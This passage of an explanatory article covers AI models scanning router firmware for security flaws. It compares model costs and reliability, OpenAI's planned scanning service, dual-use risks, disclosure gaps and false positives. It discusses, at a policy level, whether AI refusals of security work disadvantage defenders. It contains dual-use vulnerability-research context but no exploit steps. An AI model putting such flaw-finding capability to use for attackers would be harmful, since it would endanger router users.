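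Open-weight models limit what either approach can achieve. In Echo's study, a search with the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost about $22, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Claude Mythos 5.1. GLM-5.3 found real issues that both others missed, but was the least reliable at judging what an attacker could exploit. An attacker whose request is refused can therefore switch to an open-weight model and accept more wasted effort. Provos argues that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers using unrestricted open-weight models do not face them.

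He is probably right about skilled attackers. Refusals may still stop or slow beginners, who would struggle to set up an open-weight model and sort through its mistakes. But beginners are unlikely to manage a radio attack anyway, so refusals probably do more to protect a router's web pages than its radio code.

### Scanning firmware for makers

Access programmes mostly help people who already look for flaws. OpenAI's planned firmware scanning service, which Brockman announced at a *Fortune* conference on 8 December 2026, is for companies. Forlini reports that Brockman said OpenAI had begun working with partners and that companies' heads of security were eager for the service. He did not name the partners or give a price or launch date. OpenAI may go public in 2027, and Forlini notes that security products could become an important source of revenue.

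In Brockman's account of his travel router, the model copied the firmware from the router over a wireless connection with "no password, no authentication", and the router evidently accepted an altered version. A router that checked for its maker's signature would have rejected that version, leaving Brockman with a list of flaws and no way to fix them. Many customers of a scanning service could have the same problem.

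The service would be most useful to companies that can demand or install a fix. Router makers may receive some of a chipmaker's code only in compiled form, and a scan could find flaws in it before the router goes on sale. Internet providers could have a gateway scanned before ordering hundreds of thousands of them, when the manufacturer has a strong reason to fix any flaws found. Both uses would help even if attackers also had AI, although attackers could still find flaws that the scan missed.

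Scanning is also dual use, because anyone can download the firmware of many routers and submit it. Forlini does not mention how OpenAI will check that a customer has a legitimate reason, or whether it will tell a maker about flaws found in another company's scan. Disclosure to the maker matters most for shared code. If one provider learned of a flaw like WPSplinter through a private scan and replaced only its own gateways, other providers' customers would remain exposed.

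False positives could also reduce the value of a scan. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme for open-source software, the models produced so many false reports that engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduced and checked each finding before sending it to the developers. Firmware would need similar checking, so a service that delivered only a list of possible flaws would leave much of the work to the customer.
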